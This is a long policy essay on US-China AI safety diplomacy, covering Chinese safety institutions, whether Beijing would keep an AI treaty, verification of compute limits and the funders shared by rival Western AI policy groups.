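An article like this would matter more if its language spread to speeches by senior leaders, accounts of Politburo meetings and draft regulations, where analysts will look for the phrase. If the phrase appears only in articles by scholars, the cautious reading will seem more plausible.

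### What each camp takes from the two studies

#### The Chinese counterparts

Elmgren and Guest named five institutions as the most promising for foreign safety institutes to approach:

- **CAICT**, a think tank inside China's industry ministry, for testing models
- **Shanghai AI Lab**, for technical research and testing
- **TC260**, for standards
- **Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance**, for international cooperation
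- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence**, also for international cooperation

Elmgren and Guest's list proved fairly accurate. When CnAISDA launched in Paris four months later, its members included CAICT, the Shanghai lab, the Beijing academy and Tsinghua. They hadn't listed another member, CCID, an industrial research centre under the same ministry as CAICT. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member because it has little connection to AI, and suggest it may be there to represent industrial development.

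The list supports the argument that Western governments have people to talk to in China. But Elmgren and Guest warn that some forms of engagement may do more harm than good, and say they don't endorse all cooperation with the institutions they name as promising. For example, they consider Peng Cheng Lab less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military, even though its director has spoken about severe risks from AI.

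They also advise against working with the Cyberspace Administration of China because it is the country's main censor. But the agency must review generative AI before companies can offer it to the public, and if China ever blocked a model for safety reasons, this agency would probably make the decision. The institutions best suited to talks therefore lack the power that an agreement would need most.

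Sceptics can also take the study out of context by citing only its evidence of political censorship. Air Street Press, which objected to China's role in writing AI rules, pointed out that Chinese officials use "safety" to justify such censorship. The tests that Elmgren and Guest describe confirm this, but some also cover dangers that worry Western researchers. One Shanghai AI Lab benchmark tests whether a model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A CAICT test looks for "appeals for rights" in a model's answers, which may reflect concern about losing control of AI.

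#### CnAISDA

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, has presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Supporters of cooperation can use this to argue that China has built what other countries have. But Singer and colleagues found large differences. The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and has more than 100 staff. As of June 2025, CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it didn't test models, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English, which Elmgren and Guest had treated as a warning sign in an earlier network announced by Yi Zeng.

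MIRI's memo on promising signals quotes Yao, Xue and Zeng, who are all involved in CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think these experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk and may have some influence on Xi. But they add that the group holds a minority position in Chinese AI policy and that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions, neither of which the memo mentions.

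Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, took Xi's public letter praising Yao as a sign that the cautious side was gaining influence. Singer and colleagues also mention the letter, but write that Xi was praising Yao's scientific work. Xi might also have approved of Yao's warnings, but Yao's standing as the country's only Turing Award winner is enough to explain the letter.

Sceptics can point to the association's name, which puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be a way of stressing safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that Chinese scientists know which words please Western journals and that a statement by someone at Peking University doesn't show that the country's elite takes AI risk seriously.

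This warning about statements is fair, but it doesn't explain everything Singer and colleagues found. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao warned that people would "be eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Only three had signed the international commitments from Seoul by early 2025. If the companies only wanted to impress foreigners, more would likely have signed the Seoul commitments than the Chinese ones. The Chinese commitments could still be worth little in practice, since companies may sign to please the ministry that guides the alliance.

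Fu's op-ed about CnAISDA also shows that concern about safety can coexist with national interest. She argued that open-source models, in which China is strong, may be easier to misuse but make problems easier to detect. She openly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models as open source could lead to catastrophe. Anyone who cites Fu as an ally on safety can expect her to oppose at least some of the restrictions Bengio supports.

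#### Whether China is racing

Similar selection affects the debate about whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about Chinese priorities. The editor's introduction to Di Dongsheng's *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay, gives this some support by describing the Chinese leadership as more interested, so far, in applying AI to specific tasks than in pursuing superintelligence. But CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) points to an NBC News article, to which CSET's Helen Toner contributed, that challenged the idea that China cares only about practical uses. The article's main example was Alibaba, which had publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence.

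Both descriptions can be right, because one is about China's leadership and the other is about a company. Xi could favour practical uses while Alibaba's researchers pursue superintelligence, at least until the two efforts compete for the same chips. People who claim that "China" is or isn't racing often don't say whose plans they mean.

### Weak points in the evidence

Some of the most important information isn't public. Even after dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues couldn't determine which government department had backed CnAISDA. They thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, whose primary job is promoting growth.

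Access to Chinese sources has also become harder. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, restricted foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that research by American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt Beijing to limit foreign access to Chinese data. Elmgren and Guest archive the web pages they cite in case they are deleted, but this doesn't help with material that is never published.

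China sanctioned MERICS in 2021 in retaliation for European sanctions over Xinjiang. Sanctioned analysts can still read Chinese documents, but it is much harder for them to meet the people who write them. In response, researchers elsewhere may soften their criticism to protect their own access. Those who have already lost access have less reason to be polite, but also less chance to correct their mistakes in conversation.

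So few people do this work that some of them fill several roles. Oliver Guest helped write both studies discussed above and the guide to running unofficial talks. Scott Singer, the lead author of the CnAISDA study, has argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cooperation with China on AI testing. These overlapping roles don't make their findings wrong, and the CnAISDA study includes plenty that would disappoint a supporter of cooperation. But when the same person studies potential Chinese partners and recommends talks with them, readers should check whether the recommendation follows from the evidence.

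Financial interests can affect what these groups study. Trivium needs clients who want to do business in or with China, and newsletters need subscribers. CSET began with a large grant from Coefficient Giving. That funder's interest in catastrophic risk may make the subject seem more prominent in the English-language literature than it is in China.

Concordia's position is perhaps the most complicated, because it needs Chinese institutions to keep working with it and foreign ones to believe that cooperation is worthwhile. It therefore has reasons to describe Chinese AI safety favourably. Yet according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how treaties might fail, Concordia's 2025 report describes enforcement by two leading Chinese agencies as campaign-style, "selective and uneven". The post concludes that such regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce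 an international treaty, though this doesn't have to be a fatal flaw. Concordia's criticism of enforcement is more credible than its praise would be, because it gains little from making Chinese regulation look weak.

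## Would China keep an agreement

Chinese regulators enforce AI rules unevenly at home, so they might enforce a treaty unevenly even if Beijing meant to keep it. The usual objection to an AI treaty is harsher, and says that Beijing would sign and then cheat. It has three premises:

1. China would gain by breaking the agreement.
2. Nobody would see the breach.
3. Nobody could punish it in time.

If all three premises are true, a treaty would slow down only the countries that kept it. To defeat the objection, campaigners have to refute either the first premise or both of the others, because catching a breach achieves little if it goes unpunished, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter a government that doesn't expect to be caught.

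### The case that Beijing would cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control "because Beijing intends to cheat". According to the paper, US law largely makes companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party can make sure that Chinese companies don't. The paper also argues that China is behind in AI, so it would benefit from slowing other countries down while it speeds up.

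This version of the argument is strong because it requires only that Chinese leaders could break a rule more quietly than Americans could, not that they are unusually dishonest. An engineer who noticed a secret training run at an American company could go to a journalist or a court, while a Chinese engineer would take a much bigger risk by doing so.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used to be the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way. He thinks such an agreement would be "impossible to verify" and that China probably wouldn't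 keep it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, similarly told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

McGuire doesn't think the problem is permanent, however. He expects that if the American lead were much wider, Beijing would comply for fear that superior American models could detect a breach and help punish it. That is hard to reconcile with "impossible to verify", and his actual position seems to be that verification depends on who has the better tools.

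#### What the cited cases show

**Trade.** Dodge and Hochberg say China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to block enforcement. Their one concrete example is an article on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. The trade deal of January 2020 is easier to check. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, but bought less than 60% of the total it had committed to. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall. The shortfall was visible in the trade figures, but the United States imposed no new penalty for it at the time. The case therefore supports the third premise but not the second.

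**Cyber espionage.** Dodge and Hochberg also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to run 80–90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. According to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese AI laboratories in September 2026 of systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is standard industry practice.

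These cases show that China competes hard and can do so covertly, but neither the spying nor the distillation broke a treaty. A closer precedent is the promise that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to hack companies to steal their trade secrets. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the deal. By late 2018, a senior National Security Agency official had said publicly that China was breaking the agreement, which had no inspectors and no penalty for violations.

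Dodge and Hochberg mention three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 with misleading server makers about where restricted Nvidia chips were going. The case shows how hard it is to track chips, but it is little evidence of whether China keeps its promises, because China never agreed to the export controls.

**Arms control.** McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "poor", but he names no commitment that it broke.

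All this is a good reason not to rely on a promise alone. It is much weaker evidence of how China would behave with inspectors in its data centres, because none of the agreements that sceptics cite involved similar inspections.

### What campaigners reply

#### Cheating could be fatal for the cheater

A MIRI researcher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that superintelligence threatens everyone, no matter who builds it. On this view, a secret Chinese project would endanger Beijing as much as Washington, so China would gain nothing by breaking the treaty. MIRI points out that some Chinese scientists share this fear. Yi Zeng, for example, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

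But the answer works only if China's leaders believe it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a widespread confidence that if an AI system went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Officials who think this way may expect to be able to break an agreement safely. Even a leader terrified of American superintelligence might trust Chinese engineers to control a Chinese one.

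AI safety practice in China is also mixed. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

Several people think only a frightening event would change minds. McGuire notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis, and that China has never had a similar experience. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, told the Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps might "need some accident or crisis". *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sketches a scenario for a verified slowdown that also begins after a warning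 shot.

#### Large projects are hard to hide

In response to the second premise, the campaigners argue that a big training run needs many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, both of which leave traces. This is partly a technical question, and the methods are described later in this section.

#### Countries can agree on penalties beforehand

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest enforceable agreements that would leave a country worse off if it violated them than if it complied. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent people in every kind of thinking. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust.

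Agreeing on penalties in advance saves the months governments would otherwise spend arguing about them, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to prove a breach. It also can't make a government carry out a threat that would hurt its own economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement and offer severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

A harsher penalty would be sabotaging the offending project. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that as security improves, missiles might be the only threat left. One country might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden model was being trained there.

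The American lead makes a milder response to a breach possible. Suppose both countries stop while China is seven months behind, and China secretly starts again. For about seven months it would only be catching up with what Americans could already do. If inspectors found the project in that time, the United States could resume work without having fallen behind, provided it had kept its teams and data centres ready. This time to respond is one of the better reasons for wanting both chip controls and a treaty.

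### Washington could cheat too

Chinese commentators have the same worry about the United States. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote shortly before Xi's September visit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules bind its own companies. Dodge and Hochberg think the United States is much less likely to cheat, because American institutions prevented cheating under earlier arms treaties.

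That may be true of secret breaches, but the United States can also leave an agreement openly. In 2018 it withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. If China had stopped its most advanced AI work under a treaty, a sudden American withdrawal could harm China as much as American cheating would.

The United States could also hide more computing power than China could. China has one-seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times. If inspectors missed 1% of the computing power in each country, the United States would have seven times as much hidden computing power as China. American developers would also start closer to superintelligence. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections, and each government might have to admit inspectors to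 its own data centres in order to inspect the other's.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that breaking the agreement brings a country a gain G if nobody notices, and a loss L if someone does. If the probability of detection is p, the expected value of a breach is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative, so the breach doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + L).

If a country gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 4 when caught, cheating is a bad bet as long as inspectors catch more than 1/5, or 20%, of breaches. If the gain is 20 and the loss is still 4, they must catch more than 20/24, or 83%. Bringing the threshold back down to 20% would require a loss of 80, which is probably more than any trade sanction could inflict.

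The formula assumes that a cheater who is caught keeps nothing. But if the penalty comes late, the cheater may keep some fraction k of the gain, and the threshold becomes

p > G / ((1 − k)G + L).

The third premise hardly matters for a modest prize but can be decisive for a huge one. If the cheater keeps half the gain, the threshold for the small prize rises only from 20% to 22%. For the large prize it would be 143%, so even certain detection wouldn't deter cheating. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 4, a cheater certain to be caught still benefits if it can keep more than a fifth of the gain.

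The dispute therefore depends largely on how decisive each side thinks superintelligence would be. Dodge and Hochberg expect AI to help determine who shapes the world order, so for them G is very large. MIRI expects nobody to control superintelligence, so for them G is negative and China would have good reason to comply even if nobody were watching. For a case between these extremes, suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of winning. It stops being attractive only if the catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A decision to cheat would depend on the leaders' own estimates, and nobody outside Beijing knows what Chinese leaders' estimates are.

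Modest agreements are much easier to protect against cheating. Neither government would gain much from letting a terrorist group use AI to make a biological weapon, and even McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in preventing it. Weak verification may be enough for such a deal. The Korea Times article proposes an even more modest step, in which each side would see what the other fears and is doing about it, instead of negotiating a package deal.

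### The game in four versions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four payoff matrices to argue that racing to AGI isn't in a country's own interest. Each country chooses whether to race or hold back, and each matrix after the first changes one payoff from the matrix before it.

| What the matrix assumes | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
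| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | **1** | 0 |
| Winning is less decisive | 3 | **3** | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | **5** | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first matrix is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better for each country whatever the other does. In the second, both countries get a lower payoff if they both race, because of the dangers of a race, which include loss of control, misuse and a war to stop a rival from winning. Faster development also leaves less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. These dangers make the race worse for both countries but don't give either a reason to stop.

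The third matrix reduces the reward for racing alone, because a country that is slightly ahead may not be able to dominate a rival that could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. They are technically right, but racing still never does worse than holding back. The two options score the same if the other side holds back, and if the other side races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so a cautious government would still race.

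Their case for restraint therefore depends on the last matrix, an assurance game in which each side does best by holding back if its rival does too. They raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation can reduce the dangers without making war more likely. But part of that benefit comes from the verification and enforcement they propose, and Dodge and Hochberg dispute that these would work.

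Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sensibly warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But a government needs the numbers to work out how confident it must be that the other side will hold back. With the payoffs in the last matrix, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than 33% likely to do the same. If joint restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would stay the same, but the threshold would rise to 91%.

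They also don't say whether a country should race if it were certain its rival would. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and each can influence the other's choice.

### Finding a hidden project

#### Three sources of evidence

A **chip registry** would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre and record every resale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. The registry's weakness is that it could miss chips that left the factory before it began or that a factory never reported.

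**Inspections** would check that the chips are where the registry lists them and that their owners use them as declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists ways to cheat even at a declared data centre. The operator could mix extra chips in with the ordinary servers, put them in a secret room, or move them during the inspection to an area the inspectors have already checked. Inspectors could respond by counting the chips in server rooms, leaving cameras on site and searching whatever leaves the building. Scher and colleagues would also allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site.

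**Power monitoring** looks for sites that use more electricity than their stated purpose would explain. It needs the least cooperation, but it works only for large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* puts the demand of a data centre with 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, probably too little to stand out. Computing per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years the same computing would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

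Dodge and Hochberg object that the same model could do legal work, write scam emails and help a biologist with proteins, all in one day, and that an inspector would see no difference. (They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.) This is a serious problem for a red line that forbids particular uses, but less of one for a cap on training, since an inspector can count chips and estimate how much they have computed without knowing what the model is for.

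They also say that computing time, models, talent and electricity aren't suited to inspections or caps, yet they want Washington to control chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools much more strictly. If Washington can do that, it must be able to locate many of the chips. A cap is harder to enforce than export controls, though, because a few thousand chips can make it fail, while export controls can succeed as long as most chips don't reach China.

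#### What has been tested

No two rival governments have tried these methods on each other's AI data centres. American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. A treaty registry would have advantages the Commerce Department lacks, including access to Chinese sites and records, but it would also have to find the chips already missing.

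Most published work on verification methods is theoretical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking compliance with a research ban. Some would uncover covert projects, and others would monitor high-risk organizations or check how they use their declared chips. The paper ranks the mechanisms by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

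Engineers are working on some of the components. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that an inspector could later check the operator's account of how the chips were used. The method doesn't require a processor that both countries trust, which helps when each suspects the other of tampering. It doesn't help inspectors find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues expect that controls built into the chips themselves would take years to develop.

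Nobody has measured p, the probability the threshold depends on. One way to estimate it would be to have one team hide a few thousand chips and another try to find them.

#### Why the problem gets harder

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping anyone from escaping the control regime, preventing uncontrolled chip purchases, and detecting hidden capacity. It concludes that detecting hidden capacity is the first of these to become impractical as violations require less computing power.

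A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. It assumes a forbidden training run of 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1, and, as before, an H100 that performs 10^15 useful operations per second. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, the run would need one twenty-seventh as much after three years.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time needed now | Time needed in three years |
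|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 MW | 32 years | 14 months |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 7.6 months | 9 days |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 3.8 months | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 12 days | 10 hours |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s. If a site with 5,000 had a 5% chance of being discovered in each month of training, the chance over 7.6 months would be about 32%, which is enough to deter cheating for the small prize but not for the large one. Over nine days the chance would be about 1%, too low to deter cheating for either prize.

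The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. A secret project would need time to collect its chips, build the site and run many experiments before the final training run. Each step gives inspectors another chance to detect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that frontier AI may continue to need large clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. A research ban like MIRI's would also slow improvements in algorithms, though a few people with laptops are much harder to find than a data centre.

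Better verification can also make a treaty harder to accept, because inspectors might learn company secrets or notice unrelated military work. Rendall and colleagues therefore treat whether monitoring would work and whether states would accept it as separate questions. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might then provide several years to make AI safer, but it couldn't prevent superintelligence forever.

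### One treaty that worked and one that failed

#### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had been negotiating a complete ban for years, but the Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory. So they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes. The banned tests could be detected from abroad, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris, so no country had to admit inspectors. Both superpowers largely kept the agreement.

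An AI treaty could copy the 1963 nuclear test ban by limiting only what outsiders can see, such as training runs in very large data centres. But just as nuclear testing moved underground, AI developers would move to smaller sites, where they could do more each year as algorithms improved.

The treaty is evidence that bitter rivals can keep an agreement, but weaker evidence that China would. China refused to sign, tested its first bomb in 1964, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It was far behind in nuclear weapons then, much as it is behind in AI chips now.

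#### The Treaty of Versailles

After the First World War, the victors limited Germany's army and banned the country from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany broke the limits, first in secret and then openly under Hitler. Dodge and Hochberg stress that the other countries knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. The treaty therefore failed on the third premise, and better verification wouldn't have saved it.

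Campaigners who rely on penalties agreed in advance risk finding that governments don't impose them. A government can easily promise a sanction that would hurt its own country, but it will be tempted to postpone it, especially if the breach looks small. Automatic penalties might help, but governments that want to avoid a confrontation can still question the evidence.

Versailles is also a poor model for a voluntary agreement. The victors imposed limits on a defeated Germany that they largely escaped, so Germany had little reason to want the treaty to survive. In that respect the treaty resembles McGuire's plan more than MIRI's. McGuire wants the United States to negotiate from so far ahead that China "would have little leverage", and expects fear of reprisal to make Beijing comply. That might work while the lead lasted. If Chinese developers began to catch up, Beijing would have less to fear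 from breaking the agreement and would probably feel little loyalty to terms it had accepted when it was weak.

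## Funders and careers shared by the rival groups

Organizations that disagree about chip controls and treaties often have the same funders. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, pays for research at RAND, where Lennart Heim argued for stronger controls. It also supports the Safe AI Forum, which gets Western and Chinese scientists to sign joint statements. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

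Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the other donor who funds groups on every side. He donates on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which in 2026 also advised Moskovitz. That year the two men supported a protest movement that wants to pause AI, a think tank that wants stronger export controls, and a group in Oxford that studies China.

### Who pays whom

The table lists the grants that bear most directly on China policy. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its entries come from pages published under the old name. The figures for Georgetown's CSET and the Center for AI Safety come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), and the date of the latest RAND gift comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND* (2026). For joint grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz, the table lists Tallinn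 first.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | CSET | $55 million, then $42 million | 2019 and 2021 | Launch, then further support |
| Coefficient Giving | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Policy training and a research fund |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | Several projects, including a China research centre |
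| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $2.5 million | 2024 | Policy training and a research fund |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $6 million | August 2024 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Coefficient Giving | Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 | March 2025 | Project on chip controls |
| Coefficient Giving | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | About $11.5 million | April 2025 | AI policy research |
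| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $10 million | September 2025 | AI evaluation and testing |
| Coefficient Giving | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 in two grants | By late 2025 | AI policy work |
| Tallinn | Safe AI Forum and its dialogues | $1.08 million in two grants | 2024 | General support |
| Tallinn | Institute for Security and Technology | $400,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Tallinn | Center for AI Safety | $300,000 | 2024 | Research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security |
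| Tallinn | RAND | $1 million | 2025 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| Tallinn | MIRI | $1.607 million | 2025 | Matching pledge |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 and $480,000 | 2026 | General support |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 and $1,246,000 | 2026 | General support |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | IAPS | $10,000 and $465,000 | 2026 | General support |
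| Tallinn and Moskovitz | Foundation for American Innovation | $254,000 and $785,000 | 2026 | General support |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $300,000, then $150,000 | 2025 and 2026 | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
| Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Not stated | By 2024 | Meetings in neutral countries |
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | More than $600 million in cryptocurrency | 2021 | Unconditional gift |

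According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the figures for Tallinn and Moskovitz are recommendations, and a few may never become grants. A matching pledge pays out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

#### Dialogue conveners

Coefficient Giving's five gifts to RAND in the table total $34.5 million, about thirty times what it gave the Safe AI Forum. The gap doesn't show that the funder prefers controls to talks, because meetings of scientists cost far less than a research centre. One of the gifts was also partly for a training programme and RAND's graduate school, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023).

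The Safe AI Forum seems to depend on very few donors. The grants it received in the table total about $2.7 million, with 43% from Coefficient Giving, 40% from Tallinn and 17% from the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grants. The Berggruen Institute, which helps pay for the Brookings talks, also collaborated on the forum's 2024 meeting in Venice.

Guest and colleagues advised organizers of US-China AI talks to find funders that neither country regards as partisan. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn do not fit that description well. A Chinese scientist who looked up their grants would find that they also pay for work on chip controls and for a centre at RAND, which does research for the Pentagon.

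The Brookings talks have less of this problem. Brookings names Berggruen and Minderoo as the funders, and neither is known for work on chip controls. At a public session in January 2025, Colin Kahl of Brookings said the talks "would not be possible without the support of the Minderoo Foundation", according to *‘No Harm to Citizens’*. But Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, made his fortune selling iron ore, mostly to China, so American sceptics might not regard him as neutral either.

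#### Treaty campaigners

Coefficient Giving's support for treaty campaigners is older or less direct. It gave MIRI about $7.7 million in 2020, when MIRI was mainly doing technical research and had no draft treaty. It also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later signed the red-lines call but works on many things besides treaties.

Moskovitz's $480,000 for PauseAI is more surprising, because he invested in Anthropic in 2021 and a general pause would stop the company from training its next model. Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, gave PauseAI twice as much. A donor trying to protect his profits from AI would hardly fund a campaign to halt its development, though both men may still hope to profit from it. Tallinn also supports CeSIA and The Future Society, the two nonprofits that run the red-lines call. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $145,000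 of his money for CeSIA and $42,000 for The Future Society, plus matching pledges for both. It also recommended $277,000 of Moskovitz's money for The Future Society.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the exception because it hardly needs donors. FLI's *Annual Report 2024* puts its income that year at about $85,000 and its spending at $17.4 million. It covered the difference from an endowment funded by a 2021 gift from Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The gift was unconditional, so Buterin had no grant to withhold when he publicly distanced himself from the institute in March 2026.

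FLI, which campaigns for a treaty, is also a funder. In the second half of 2023 it supplied $252,000 of the $253,000 recommended for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a China-watching group. Tallinn sits on FLI's board.

#### Technology that both camps want

In 2024 FLI, Tallinn and another donor, Blake Borgeson, put about $4.1 million, including $1 million from FLI, into "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". These are mechanisms built into AI chips or their housing that could enforce rules about how the chips are used. One recipient, TamperSec, received more funding from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026 for hardware security that would help with verification and protect model weights.

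This technology, like chips that verify their location, could help enforce either a treaty or American export controls. FLI hasn't taken a side on those controls, but it will have little control over who uses the technology once it exists.

#### Control advocates outside this network

The Hudson Institute, the America First Policy Institute and FDD do not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, which goes back to 2019. These are the control advocates whose reasons are mostly military and political. Most of the shared money goes to organizations that worry about catastrophic AI risk, whatever they conclude about China.

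The large Washington think tanks fall between the two groups and have varied sources of funding. RAND earns most of its income from US government agencies. CNAS and CSIS receive donations from defence contractors and technology companies, but CNAS has also had several Coefficient Giving grants, and CSIS received $291,000 from Tallinn for its AI governance project in 2023. Corporate donors' interests also differ, since a defence contractor may gain from rivalry with China, while a chipmaker loses sales when Washington tightens export controls.

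AI companies mainly fund technical work through these channels. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round in which the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. The fund also supports FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that raised over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists CSET and Coefficient Giving among its other supporters.

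Tallinn granted $580,000 to the Safe AI Forum through FAR.AI, the receiving charity, which handled the money on the forum's behalf. The grant is therefore very weak evidence of a link between OpenAI and talks with Chinese scientists, even though both have connections to FAR.AI.

### Where people have moved

#### Jason Matheny and his colleagues

Critics mention Jason Matheny's career more than any other. He directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, before becoming CSET's founding director in 2019. He then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and became head of RAND in July 2022. From September to December 2023, he also served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

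Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded CSET's launch under Matheny and later gave RAND several gifts to spend at his discretion. In explaining the 2024 gift, it cited his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for confidence. He spent part of the gift money on China research, which a funder interested only in chip restrictions would have had no obvious reason to want.

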